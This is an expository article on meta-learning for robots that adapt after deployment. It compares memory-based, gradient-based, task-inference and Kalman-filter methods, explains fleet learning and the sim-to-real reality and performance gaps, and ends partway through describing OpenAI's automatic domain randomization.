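# Meta-learning for continuous adaptation: learning after deployment, sharing updates across many copies, and failures in moving from simulation to reality

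## Learning to adapt: the basic ideas

Meta-learning, often called "learning to learn", is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience. Ordinary training instead aims to make a system good at one job. Learning quickly matters when conditions after deployment differ from anything the designers planned for. Much of the research concerns robots, because their bodies wear, their surroundings vary from one building to the next, and nobody can list every fault in advance.

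In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) locked one knee of a four-legged robot while it was walking. The robot tipped and shifted its weight for two or three seconds, then walked on its other three legs. This fault is a convenient example for comparing what three different controllers would do.

The simplest approach is a fixed policy. A policy is the learned function that turns an agent's observations into actions, which here means turning joint readings into motor commands. If a fixed policy responds only to the current readings, it keeps producing commands suited to four working legs after one leg fails. Unless those commands also happen to suit three legs, the robot will keep falling.

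A policy with memory also takes in a record of recent commands and how the joints responded. Once the knee locks, commands to it stop having their usual effect. This changes the record, and therefore the policy's output, even though the network's weights don't change. The robot in *LocoFormer* recovered this way.

Now suppose that the robot has no such memory but belongs to a fleet of several hundred. Its bad knee makes it fall, and it does not get up. Overnight, the operator collects the logs from every robot, including the record of this fall, and trains the shared policy further on them. The new version goes out to the fleet in the morning. It comes too late to help the robot when it fell, but robots that have never had knee trouble now have a controller that may cope with it.

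### Policies, rewards and tasks

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train policies like these. The policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. A walking robot, for example, might gain reward for keeping to the commanded speed and lose it for wasting torque. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

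Researchers describe the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rule that assigns rewards, the distribution of starting states, the discount on later rewards, and the length of an episode. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A real robot rarely observes the whole state. Its joint sensors, and its camera if it has one, don't directly measure how slippery the floor is.

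In meta-learning, a task is one such process, with its own goal, physics or body. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that tasks in practice tend to share their states and actions and to differ in reward, physics or starting point. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game in which the car and the controls stay the same while the weather changes the track. Each degree of slipperiness makes a separate task. Most knowledge of driving carries over from one task to the next, but the agent has to learn, preferably quickly, how much grip the car has in each new task.

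### Training for the adaptation itself

Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one MDP. In meta-reinforcement learning, the objective is the agent's performance after it has had a chance to adapt, averaged over a distribution of tasks.

Two nested loops do the work. The inner loop is the adaptation: it takes experience from one task and produces a policy adjusted to that task. The outer loop is the meta-training. It draws a task, runs the inner loop on it for several episodes, measures the returns, and alters the inner loop so that it would have done better. Then it draws another task and repeats. In a slightly simplified version of the formula that Beck and colleagues give, the outer loop maximises

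$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\ldots,\tau_H}\Big[\sum_{i=K+1}^{H}G(\tau_i)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for whatever the outer loop can change, $M$ for a task drawn from the distribution, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_H$ for the $H$ episodes the agent spends on that task, and $G(\tau_i)$ for the return of episode $i$. The first $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tasks, and the second is an average over the possible outcomes of those episodes. $K$ is the number of practice episodes at the start, whose returns do not count.

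The choice of $K$ affects the behaviour that training produces. If the first few episodes are unscored, reckless experiments in them carry no penalty, so training favours them whenever they reveal something useful. With $K=0$, every stumble counts from the first step. This seems more realistic for a machine that can break. Liu and colleagues' objective is of this type, since it adds up reward over all of a robot's attempts, including early falls.

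The inner loop can be a few steps of weight adjustment, or it can be memory alone. Beck and colleagues explain why by treating the task's identity as a hidden part of the state. The agent does not know which track or body it has, but its past actions and their consequences provide evidence. A policy that takes in this whole history can therefore also serve as the inner loop. If the outer loop has trained it over enough tasks, its behaviour adapts suitably as the history changes, while its weights stay fixed. This is usually called in-context adaptation.

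How does any of this differ from training a robot somewhere and then fine-tuning it on site? Beck and colleagues answer with a robot chef. One could train it in a single practice kitchen and fine-tune it in the customer's, but the practice stage would then take no account of the fine-tuning to come. Meta-training would use many kitchens, and would reward the robot for whatever makes the next kitchen quick to learn, such as looking in the cupboards early and remembering where the pots are. (They call the chef an aspirational example; actual applications are narrower.)

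The method has two drawbacks. First, meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training, because it trains a learning procedure and not just a behaviour. Training *LocoFormer* took about 500 times the computation of training a controller for one robot, though the training covered some 100,000 simulated bodies. Second, the outer loop fits the learning procedure to the training tasks, so the procedure may work badly on tasks unlike them. Hoppmann and Scholz therefore insist that the proper test of a meta-learner uses whole tasks held back from training, and measures performance after the agent has adapted to each.

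### Three timescales of improvement

A deployed agent can improve over seconds, minutes to hours, or hours to days. These timescales are approximate, and it is more useful to distinguish improvements by where the change is stored and how many machines receive it.

Adaptation that happens within seconds is stored in one machine's memory. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier walking policies used only a few hundred milliseconds of history, which can be enough for a controller built around one body but is too little to identify an unfamiliar one. Memory can also span several attempts at a task. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a robot policy that takes in accumulated interactions, rewards and end-of-attempt signals. The policy's success rate improves with that experience, although its parameters never change. But memory is limited. A six-layer network of the *LocoFormer* type can use at most about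 18 seconds of history, so it retains what it has learned about a broken leg only while it keeps receiving evidence of the break.

A robot can practise and update its weights over minutes to hours. Much of the recent work starts from a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a large pretrained model that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. Retraining the whole model is slow and needs a lot of data. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) instead froze the model and trained two small networks on top, one to adjust the proposed movements and one to estimate how good they were, while a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure. A few hours of practice or less raised success on a difficult screw insertion from 20% to 65%. In *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026),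 a policy that started from ten demonstrations learned to plug in a charger within 30 minutes and kept succeeding for the rest of the session, with people sometimes stepping in along the way. Final success rates across four tasks ranged from 70% to 100%, though with only 20 trials per task. These weight updates survive a restart, but they stay on the robot that learned them unless someone copies them to others.

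Over hours to days, fleet learning can update every copy. It pools the experience of many deployed machines to update one shared policy, which then goes back to all of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, ran this cycle on 16 two-armed robots and typically needed a few hours of robot time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extended it to 96 robots. Pooling helps because each robot encounters only a small part of the conditions that the fleet does, and failures that are rare on one machine occur regularly across a hundred. An operator who tests each new version before sending it out will presumably wait longer than the experimenters did.

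### What counts as meta-learning

Strictly speaking, a system meta-learns only if an outer loop has optimised how well it performs after adapting, across a distribution of tasks. *LocoFormer* meets this condition because its training objective averages over randomly generated bodies and rewards the policy for using experience to cope with each one. A long memory alone would not be enough, because training on one body in one setting would not teach the policy to use its memory to identify bodies.

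The screw-inserting robot does not pass this test. Xu and colleagues trained the link between the frozen large model and the small networks to preserve the large model's internal information in compressed form, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. No stage of training scored the system on how quickly it would learn during that reinforcement learning.

The fleet systems do not pass this test either. The vocabulary causes most confusion here, because a fleet that improves every week looks as if it is learning to learn. The objective in *Learning from Fleet Experience* is the probability that the current policy succeeds at a given task. In its supervised update, the policy learns to imitate the fleet's successful runs, with extra weight on the parts that resemble situations in which other runs failed. Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, with the same objective before and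 during deployment. Neither objective contains a term for performance after further adaptation, so both systems are repeating ordinary training on deployment data.

Hoppmann and Scholz make the same distinction. They classify many actors that pursue the same goal and share their experience as a single-task setting, because the actors have only collected data in parallel. Training one policy on several tasks at once, as Wang and colleagues do with eight, is multi-task learning, which has no outer learner.

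Large pretrained models are harder to classify. In their survey, Hoppmann and Scholz count pretraining as transfer learning, which carries knowledge from one task to another without an outer loop. Yet they also grant that agents built on the transformer, the network design behind current language models, can learn how to learn without being designed to. Whether such models count as meta-learners therefore depends on whether "meta-learning" means a training procedure or an ability. The procedural definition is narrower and probably excludes some systems that adapt well, but one can check it by reading the training objective, whereas establishing the ability takes experiments.

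Repeated retraining may well be the better engineering choice. Each round should make the policy better at the situations in the logs, but the training objective does nothing to reduce the data needed for the next round or to help a robot in the minute after its knee locks. An operator could in principle combine retraining with meta-learning by treating each robot or site as a task and meta-training across them. Neither of these fleet systems does this.

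### Simulation and its two gaps

Meta-training needs a great many tasks, and for robots most of these are simulated. Building 100,000 robot bodies to teach one controller to walk would be impractical. Even with a single body, practice on hardware is expensive, takes up people's time, and is hard to repeat under identical conditions, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) points out. A simulator can run thousands of robots in parallel and faster than real time, and a policy that still moves at random can't damage any hardware.

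Every simulator is inaccurate somewhere. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments in physics, sensing, actuation or system design. For physics, Aljalbout and colleagues define it as the average discrepancy between the next state the simulator predicts and the next state that actually follows, over the situations and actions that occur in reality. They define a corresponding quantity for sensor readings.

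The performance gap concerns a particular policy. It is the absolute difference between that policy's expected return in simulation and its expected return in reality:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi)=\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, a policy that succeeds in 95% of simulated runs and 60% of real ones has a performance gap of 0.35.

The reality gap and the performance gap can differ in size because the reality gap depends only on the two environments, while the performance gap also depends on how a policy behaves in them. Suppose that a simulator gives the floor twice its real grip. A policy that takes short, flat-footed steps may walk equally well on both floors, but one that sprints, with every stride near the limit of the simulated grip, will fall on the real floor at once. The reality gap is the same for both policies. Aljalbout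 and colleagues accordingly hold that an exact copy of the real world is neither achievable in practice nor necessary for successful transfer, provided that the policy is robust to the differences. A small reality gap can also produce a large performance gap. Training sometimes finds a policy that scores well by exploiting an error in the simulator, and even a small error can ruin the transfer if the policy relies on it at every step.

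A small performance gap also doesn't prove that a policy is good. A policy that fails equally badly in simulation and in reality has a gap of zero. Because the gap is an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether the policy did better or worse in reality than in simulation. The gap is therefore of little use without the real-world return.

A policy can be robust in this sense by adapting to each floor, rather than using one cautious behaviour on all of them. If it can estimate its grip in the first few seconds, the simulator need not have had the right value for grip, as long as training covered enough different values for the estimation to generalise.

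## Choosing what changes when the agent adapts

When a robot learns in its first few seconds how slippery the floor is, it has to store that information. It can adjust all the weights of its policy, or adjust a few and hold the rest fixed. It can leave the weights alone and keep the evidence in memory. It can also reduce the evidence to a few numbers that describe the floor and feed those to the policy. The designer has to choose before meta-training starts, because the outer loop prepares the agent for one specific inner loop. Most of the basic methods date from 2016 to 2021, and Hoppmann and Scholz trace the development from these methods to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large agent that adapts through memory. More recent work tends to recombine the basic methods.

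### All the weights, by gradient steps

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept ordinary gradient descent as the inner loop and meta-learned only its starting point. Their method goes by the initials MAML. It needs a loss, a number that training tries to make small; in reinforcement learning this is the negative of the return. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the agent moves its weights $\theta$ a short way in the opposite direction:

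$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights $\theta$ so that the loss after the step is small on average across the training tasks.

An example with a single weight $\theta$ shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose two tasks each have a loss of the form $\tfrac12 a(\theta-c)^2$, where $c$ is the best value of the weight and $a$ sets how steeply the loss rises away from it. The first task has $a=1$ and $c=0$, the second has $a=3$ and $c=4$, and the step size is 0.25.

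Ordinary training on both tasks minimises the average loss, which puts the weight at 3, closer to the steeper task. Now allow the agent one gradient step after it learns which task it faces. The gradient is $a(\theta-c)$, so a step multiplies the distance from the target by $1-\alpha a$. That factor is 0.75 in the first task and 0.25 in the second. The second task corrects three quarters of its error in one step and the first corrects only a quarter, so it pays to start near the target of the slow task. The mean loss after the step is

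$$\tfrac12\left[\tfrac12\,(0.75\,\theta)^2+\tfrac32\,\big(0.25\,(\theta-4)\big)^2\right]$$

and its minimum lies at $\theta=1$, where it equals 0.56. Starting from 3 gives 1.31.

Before the step, however, the start at 1 is much worse, with a mean loss of 7 against 3. A MAML agent may perform badly until it has adapted, which is a problem if it makes its first attempts on hardware that can break.

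To find the best start exactly, the outer loop has to differentiate through the inner step, which requires second derivatives. Finn and colleagues also tried leaving these out. On a test of classifying images from one example per class, accuracy fell only from 48.7% to 48.1%, and the network computation ran about a third faster. They suggest the drop was small partly because networks of their type are almost linear locally, so the second derivatives are close to zero. In the two-task example, the second derivatives are 1 and 3, and the shortcut settles at a somewhat worse start, $\theta=2$, with a mean loss of 0.75 after the step.

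On a new task with $a=10$, the factor becomes $1-2.5=-1.5$, so each step overshoots the target and leaves the weight 1.5 times as far away on the other side. If the target is 2 and the weight starts at 1, it goes to 3.5, then to −0.25, then to 5.4, and the loss climbs from 5 to 57 in three steps. The agent would have done better not to adapt. With this step size, adaptation converges for any $a$ below 8, but training on the two tasks would not reveal this limit. A step size of 0.05 would halve the error on the new task at each step, but remove only 5% per step on the first task.

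A real agent doesn't have a formula for its loss, so it must estimate the gradient from trial runs. For their simulated running robots, Finn and colleagues used 20 runs of 200 time steps for each gradient step, and 40 runs for one of the tasks. At 50 commands a second, that is 80 to 160 seconds of movement, not counting the time to set the robot back on its feet. Each further gradient step needs new runs because the estimate requires on-policy data, meaning data produced by the current version of the policy. This is very little experience by the standards of reinforcement learning. Two or three steps were enough for good performance at new speeds and directions, while a policy pretrained on the same tasks in the ordinary way sometimes did worse than one with random starting weights. But 20 runs before the first correction is too many for a robot whose knee has just locked, because it could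 fall in each one.

The machine also has to compute gradients for the whole network, which takes more memory and time than running it. The changes, including bad ones, stay in the weights until the next update, so an operator would be wise to keep a copy of the starting weights.

### Memory, with the weights fixed

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, took the opposite approach and left the weights alone. They used a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from one time step to the next:

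$$h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},\,s_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1},\,d_{t-1})$$

The inputs are the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, the current state $s_t$, the previous action and reward, and a flag $d_{t-1}$ that marks the end of an episode. The policy chooses its next action from $h_t$. The agent keeps the hidden state between episodes of the same task and clears it when a new task begins. Since the outer loop maximises total reward over all episodes, it favours networks that use the first episode to explore the task. The name refers to a slow reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a fast one inside the network.

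One set of experiments used bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. Over 100 pulls on five machines, the network collected an average of 78.7 units of reward, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network collected only 439 units, compared with 464 for the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, and its performance matched that method's. The network's memory was therefore big enough to hold a good learning procedure, but training in the outer loop had not found one, so adding memory would do little to fix this problem.

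In a second experiment the agent searched a small maze for a target, then did so again in the same maze. Successful paths shortened from 52 steps to 39, though the agent occasionally forgot where the target was and searched again from scratch. On a third, fourth and fifth visit, which training had not included, the paths took 43 or 44 steps, so the agent kept most of its gain but did not improve further. These figures come from the best of several training runs, which varied a great deal.

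This approach reacts quickly because each time step requires only one pass through the network and no gradient calculation on the machine. New evidence can affect the very next command.

Later agents replaced the hidden state with attention, which lets a transformer use each stored time step individually. *LocoFormer*, the walking policy that coped with a locked knee, works this way. Attention doesn't have to compress a long history into a fixed list of numbers, but the computation grows with the length of the history. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) timed two such agents on a desktop graphics card with a history of 500 steps. TrMRL took 9 milliseconds per decision, while ECET, which also uses earlier episodes, took 105 milliseconds with 25 of them. A controller that issues 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds for each. Designers can shorten the history to save time, but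 the agent then loses the information that was cut.

Memory-based agents, whose weights stay fixed, also have no guarantee of improving with experience on a task unlike those in training. Their response to an unfamiliar history depends on weights that the outer loop trained on other tasks. Gradient descent with a small enough step at least reduces the loss on the data in hand, whatever the task.

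### An inferred description of the task

An unstructured memory mixes evidence about the task with everything else the agent needs to remember. Some designers separate the two. One network estimates a short list of numbers $z$ that describes the task, and a second network acts on the current state and $z$. In principle Bayes' rule gives the update. If $b_t(z)$ is the agent's belief about the task at time $t$, then

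$$b_{t+1}(z)\;\propto\;b_t(z)\;p(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t,z)$$

Each description becomes more or less probable depending on how well it predicted what just happened. Exact calculation is feasible only in the simplest problems, so a trained network, called the encoder, approximates it.

PEARL, the method of *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019), has an encoder that turns a batch of recorded transitions into a probability distribution over $z$. A new task has no transitions to encode at first. According to *Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent draws a value of $z$ from the prior, a standard normal distribution, keeps it for a whole episode, and only then infers $z$ from what it experienced.

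In a corridor with ten doors, one of which hides the goal, an agent of this type guesses a door, say the seventh, walks straight to it and acts on that guess until the episode ends. If a wrong guess is dangerous, the first episode is the risky one. A better explorer would check each door on its way down the corridor. *VariBAD* (2019) aims for this behaviour by giving the policy the belief itself, including how uncertain it is, so that the policy can learn when exploring is worth the time. In a small grid with a hidden goal, it performed almost as well as the best possible explorer, and from the third episode it matched an agent that knew the goal in advance. The method assumes that the designer can supply a distribution of training tasks, and it tailors exploration to those tasks.

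PEARL was attractive mainly because it needs less new experience for meta-training, since it can reuse stored data from older versions of the policy. But its encoder has to work on data that the current policy collects, and sampling the encoder's training input from the entire store made the mismatch between the two too large. Sampling that input from recently collected data kept the performance and still saved experience.

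*Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further problems with PEARL and its relatives. First, representing all tasks with a single bell curve blurs the boundaries between distinct kinds of task. Second, early in training, the encoder needs informative data to identify the task, but the policy can't collect such data until it can already do something sensible. The proposed method learns task inference on a simplified agent that has little more than a position and a velocity, using a prior that adds clusters as the data require, and then reuses the frozen result on four robot bodies. This took 38 million interactions, compared with 160 million for MELTS, an earlier method with comparable performance. Each body also received a separately trained controller, so the reduction reflects the whole arrangement and not only a better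 description of the task.

In legged robots, the unknown part is usually physical. *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) combines a base policy with an adaptation module that estimates hidden conditions, such as friction and payload, from recent states and actions. These values are known in simulation, so a designer can train the module against the right answers. On the robot, the module needs no reward because every footstep provides evidence about the ground. Kumar and colleagues trained the system entirely in simulation, and the same policy then walked over sand, pebbles, stairs and long vegetation without fine-tuning. The estimate is based on recent history, so a new estimate replaces the old one when the ground changes. The danger is that the module still produces an estimate in situations far outside its training, and the base policy acts on it.

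### A few weights, by Bayesian estimation

*OCCAM* (Sanghvi, Folk and Taylor, 2024) leaves the robot's controller in place and tunes its settings, such as how sharply a car steers back towards the middle of the track. A small network predicts how well the robot would perform over the next few seconds with any given settings, using $\hat y=\Phi w$. The main body of the network computes $\Phi$ from the candidate settings, the task and recent measurements, and stays fixed after training. Only $w$, a list of 5 to 15 weights, changes on the robot.

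After each trial the robot compares the measured performance $y$ with the prediction and updates $w$ with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements:

$$\bar\Sigma=\Sigma_t+Q,\qquad K=\bar\Sigma\,\Phi^{\top}\big(\Phi\bar\Sigma\Phi^{\top}+R\big)^{-1}$$

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+K\,(y-\Phi w_t),\qquad \Sigma_{t+1}=(I-K\Phi)\,\bar\Sigma$$

$\Sigma$ is the uncertainty about the weights, $Q$ allows for drift since the last update, and $R$ covers noise and errors in the model. $K$ determines how far a wrong prediction moves the weights. For a single weight with $\Phi=1$, $\bar\Sigma=3$ and $R=1$, $K$ is 3/4, so the weight moves three quarters of the way to the value that would explain the measurement. The uncertainty drops to 0.75. If $Q$ is 0.25, the uncertainty rises to 1 before the next measurement, and $K$ is then 1/2. $K$ settles near 0.39, so the filter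 keeps learning. With $Q=0$, $K$ would shrink towards zero, and the robot would respond less and less to change.

This update avoids the runaway in the MAML example. With one weight and one measurement, it removes a fraction $\Phi^2\bar\Sigma/(\Phi^2\bar\Sigma+R)$ of the prediction error, and that fraction stays between 0 and 1 however steep the problem is. The prediction can still be badly wrong if $\Phi$ no longer captures how the settings affect performance.

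For meta-training, Sanghvi and colleagues simulated 1,500 variants of each robot. The inner loop ran the filter on measurements from one variant, and the outer loop adjusted both the network and the filter's initial values, including $Q$ and $R$. Outside the training range, a simulated race car crashed in 13% of runs with meta-training, compared with 46% when the same filter ran on a network with ordinary training. Adaptation required 10 to 20 seconds of data.

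To compare memory and weight updates directly, Sanghvi and colleagues tested a version that read the recent history but never updated $w$, as a stand-in for methods like RMA. The figures are average final rewards in simulation, where higher is better.

| Robot | History only, inside training range | With weight updates, inside | History only, outside training range | With weight updates, outside |
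|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Quadrotor | 1.94 | 1.82 | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Inside the training range, the weight updates did not help. Outside it, they clearly helped the car and the quadrotor, but the difference for the four-legged robot is too small to mean much. These tests stayed fairly close to the training range. For example, training covered quadrotors of 20 to 90 grams, and the tests extended this to 10 to 100 grams. Wind was a harder test, since no training run had included any. In light simulated winds, the full method kept the quadrotor within 7 centimetres of its path on average, while the version without weight updates strayed by 30. This is decent evidence that relying on the history alone is not enough once conditions leave the training range. It doesn't show how RMA would have done, because RMA's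 estimate feeds a policy trained to use it, whereas here the history only helped to choose settings for an existing controller.

The method also worked on a real quadrotor, the small Crazyflie, running every three seconds on a laptop without a graphics processor. When the quadrotor carried an extra 5 grams, a fifth of its normal mass, vertical tracking error was 54% lower than with the hand-tuned controller. Training for this flight covered both the inner and outer ranges, so the flight tests transfer from simulation, not extrapolation.

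The filter keeps only its current estimate, so if old conditions return, the robot has to estimate them again. The approach also assumes that there are few settings to tune, that performance varies fairly smoothly with them, and that the robot can survive some poor choices at the start. On some robots, a wrong choice ends in a crash. The approach also sometimes settles too early on mediocre settings.

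### A memory that takes gradient steps

The agent that Najar and colleagues built, also called METTA, falls between changing memory and changing weights. Its memory within an episode is itself a small network with weights $M$, and these take a gradient step at every time step:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}-\eta_t\nabla_M\,\tfrac12\big\|f_M(k_t)-v_t\big\|^2$$

Both $k_t$ and $v_t$ are learned transformations of the same incoming experience (the state and the last action and reward), so the memory trains without outside labels. To read the memory, the agent passes a third transformation of that experience through it. Meta-training sets the transformations, the step sizes $\eta_t$ and the memory's initial weights, all of which stay fixed afterwards. At the end of an episode, the agent resets the memory network and keeps a short summary. In later episodes, the agent uses attention to select the relevant summaries,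 and its policy chooses actions based on the result and the current state.

The main test was Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its ML10 and ML45 versions train on ten and forty-five families of tasks and hold out other families for testing. Najar and colleagues compared METTA with MAML, RL², PEARL, VariBAD and three transformer agents. They gave each method the same amount of interaction and trained it five times. METTA did much better than the others on both new variations of the training families and new families. On the new families, it succeeded more than half the time and led the other methods by up to about 40 percentage points.

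Performance on variations of familiar tasks predicted performance on new ones poorly. The researchers replaced the memory with other designs, including a recurrent network of the type used in RL². Every version learned the training families well, but the recurrent one did much worse on the new families. Without summaries of earlier episodes, the success rate on ML10's new families stayed at around 30%.

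Switching off the gradient steps made little difference on ML10, where the agent can see the goal and mainly has to recognise what kind of task it has. This suggests that the gradient steps don't explain the results on new families, although Najar and colleagues present them as an extra mechanism for adapting to such tasks. The gradient steps mattered when the agent had to discover something hidden. In a pushing task with an invisible goal, they gave much higher success in the first episode, and the version without them had not caught up after 25 episodes. They also made a large difference in a maze that gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal. The full agent visited 45% of the maze on average, against 33% and 25% for two transformer agents, and needed about half as many steps.

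The new families also have much in common with the old ones, including the arm, its commands and the way the goal is displayed. All the tests ran in simulation, and the rival methods used their default settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. The memory takes about 2 milliseconds per decision however long the history grows, which is slower than a transformer with a short history but much faster than one with a long history.

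### Matching the method to the machine

| What changes | Feedback needed on the machine | Experience before the first correction | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights (MAML) | Reward or another loss | 20 to 40 runs in the original experiments | Until the next update |
| Memory (RL² and transformer successors) | Whatever inputs training used, often including reward | One time step | Until the agent clears the memory or the history runs out |
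| Task description (PEARL, VariBAD) | Observations and rewards | One episode for PEARL, one time step for VariBAD | Until new evidence changes it |
| Physical description (RMA) | Sensor readings and past commands | A short stretch of movement | As long as recent history supports it |
| Last-layer weights (OCCAM) | Measured performance | One trial of a few seconds | Until later measurements change it |
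| Memory network and summaries (METTA) | Observations and rewards | One time step | One episode for the network, one task for the summaries |

The time available to adapt rules out some options. A robot about to fall has a fraction of a second to correct itself, so the correction has to come from memory or from an estimate of the physics. A drone that has picked up a heavier load can usually fly badly for ten seconds while a filter settles. Updating all the weights with gradient steps suits a machine that can stop and practise.

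Feedback is often the tighter constraint. Simulators provide rewards at every time step, but a robot in someone's house may get none. It always has its joint readings and past commands, which is a strong practical reason to use RMA-style methods when the unknown is physical. If the unknown is what the user wants, joint readings won't reveal it, and the agent needs a reward, a demonstration or an instruction. OCCAM falls between these cases because a machine can often measure its own tracking error or speed without human help.

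The OCCAM comparison suggests choosing what to adapt by how far conditions may depart from training. If the designer can cover the likely conditions in simulation, the agent can adapt just by reading its history, and weight updates only add risk. If conditions may drift somewhat past that range, a few adjustable weights with a sensible estimate of uncertainty are worth having. None of these experiments gives good grounds for relying on fast adaptation in an entirely new kind of physical task. Such a task calls for further training, with a check after each update that the loss has fallen.

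Computing gradients for every weight of a large vision-language-action model is a heavy load for a robot's onboard computer, which is another argument for small add-on networks like those of the screw-inserting robot. Meta-learning can also reduce the training needed before deployment. *MetaVLA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a light mechanism that conditions such a model on examples from several tasks. It cut fine-tuning from 240,000 steps to 75,000 and scored up to 8% higher than OpenVLA, an existing model, on long tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. The reduction in training doesn't show that a robot would adapt faster on site.

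Sometimes the best choice is to change nothing. Outside the training range, OCCAM's race car had a higher average score than the same car with fixed, cautious, hand-tuned settings (0.40 against 0.25), but it also crashed in more runs (13% against 8%). If a crash is far worse than a slow lap, the fixed settings are the better choice.

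## Training an agent in simulation so that it can adapt on a real machine

A policy that adapts through memory gets all its training before it reaches the real machine. The designer's two main choices are how varied to make the simulated tasks and how much history to let the policy use. These choices depend on each other because varied training without memory tends to produce a cautious policy that suits no particular machine very well.

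The variety usually comes from domain randomization. Before each simulated run, the software picks physical properties such as friction, mass and motor strength at random from chosen ranges. It can also randomize visual properties such as lighting. Developers hope the real machine will then behave like another example drawn from those ranges.

### Why variety needs memory

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a very small example of the problem. A controller has to keep a number $x$, say a robot's deviation from upright, close to zero:

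$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the controller's command. The controller is not given the value of $a$, which is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without a command, the deviation grows by 10% at each step, and it also changes sign if $a$ is negative.

Suppose the controller uses only the current deviation and responds in proportion to it, so that $u_t=kx_t$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $a+k$, which must be between −1 and 1 for the deviation to shrink. That requires a $k$ between −2.1 and −0.1 if $a$ is 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 if $a$ is −1.1, so no value of $k$ works for both.

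Remembering one step is enough to solve this. Fujinami and colleagues use $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$. The previous deviation has the same sign as the current one when $a$ is positive and the opposite sign when $a$ is negative, so the command's direction relative to the current deviation changes with the sign of $a$, and it pushes against the growth in both systems. Starting from 1, the size of the deviation goes to 1.1, 1.0, 0.87 and 0.75 in both.

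A milder version shows where the caution comes from. Let $a$ be 0.9 or −0.9 with equal probability, so that deviations die away slowly on their own. A controller that knew $a$ could cancel any deviation in one step. A proportional controller without memory does best on average with $k=0$, which means doing nothing, because any push that helps in one system does more harm in the other. Similarly, a walking policy trained on both ice and carpet that can't tell them apart will probably shuffle on both.

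Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) make the general argument in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They treat the randomized simulator as a set of MDPs, with one drawn at the start of each run. The agent doesn't know which one it has, so the policy that does best on average generally depends on the history, as in other meta-learning problems.

Chen and colleagues also bound how much reward such a policy loses on the real machine, compared with the best policy for that machine. Over a run of $H$ steps, the worst possible loss is proportional to $H$. They prove that under certain conditions the loss grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{H}$, and more slowly still if there are finitely many simulators and any two of them differ clearly somewhere. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero in long runs. Roughly speaking, the agent loses some reward while it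 finds out which machine it has, and then acts almost as well as the best policy for that machine.

The proof assumes that the real machine matches one of the simulated ones and that training has found the best possible policy. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a reasonable time. Without this last assumption, the loss can again grow in proportion to $H$. For example, a robot may break its leg while finding out how slippery the floor is, and then be unable to use what it learned. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) points out that the outcome also depends heavily on the distribution of simulators the designer chooses.

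### Widening the ranges automatically: OpenAI's robot hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. An ordinary solver program worked out the sequence of moves, and the learned policy had to carry them out by turning the whole cube over (a flip) or rotating its top face. The policy was a recurrent network that chose a command 12.5 times a second and was trained entirely in simulation.

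In OpenAI's earlier work with the hand, people had tuned the randomization ranges themselves. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) adjusts them during training:

1. Every physical parameter starts with a range of zero width, fixed at the value from calibration.
2. The algorithm picks one parameter at random and sets it to one end of its current range, choosing the lower or upper end with equal probability. It draws the other parameters from within their ranges.
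3. It runs the policy in this simulator and stores the number of successes in a list for that end of that range.
4. Once the list is long enough, the algorithm averages the results and clears it. If the average reaches an upper threshold, that end of the range moves outwards by a fixed step. If the average is at or below a lower threshold, the end moves inwards. Otherwise it stays put.
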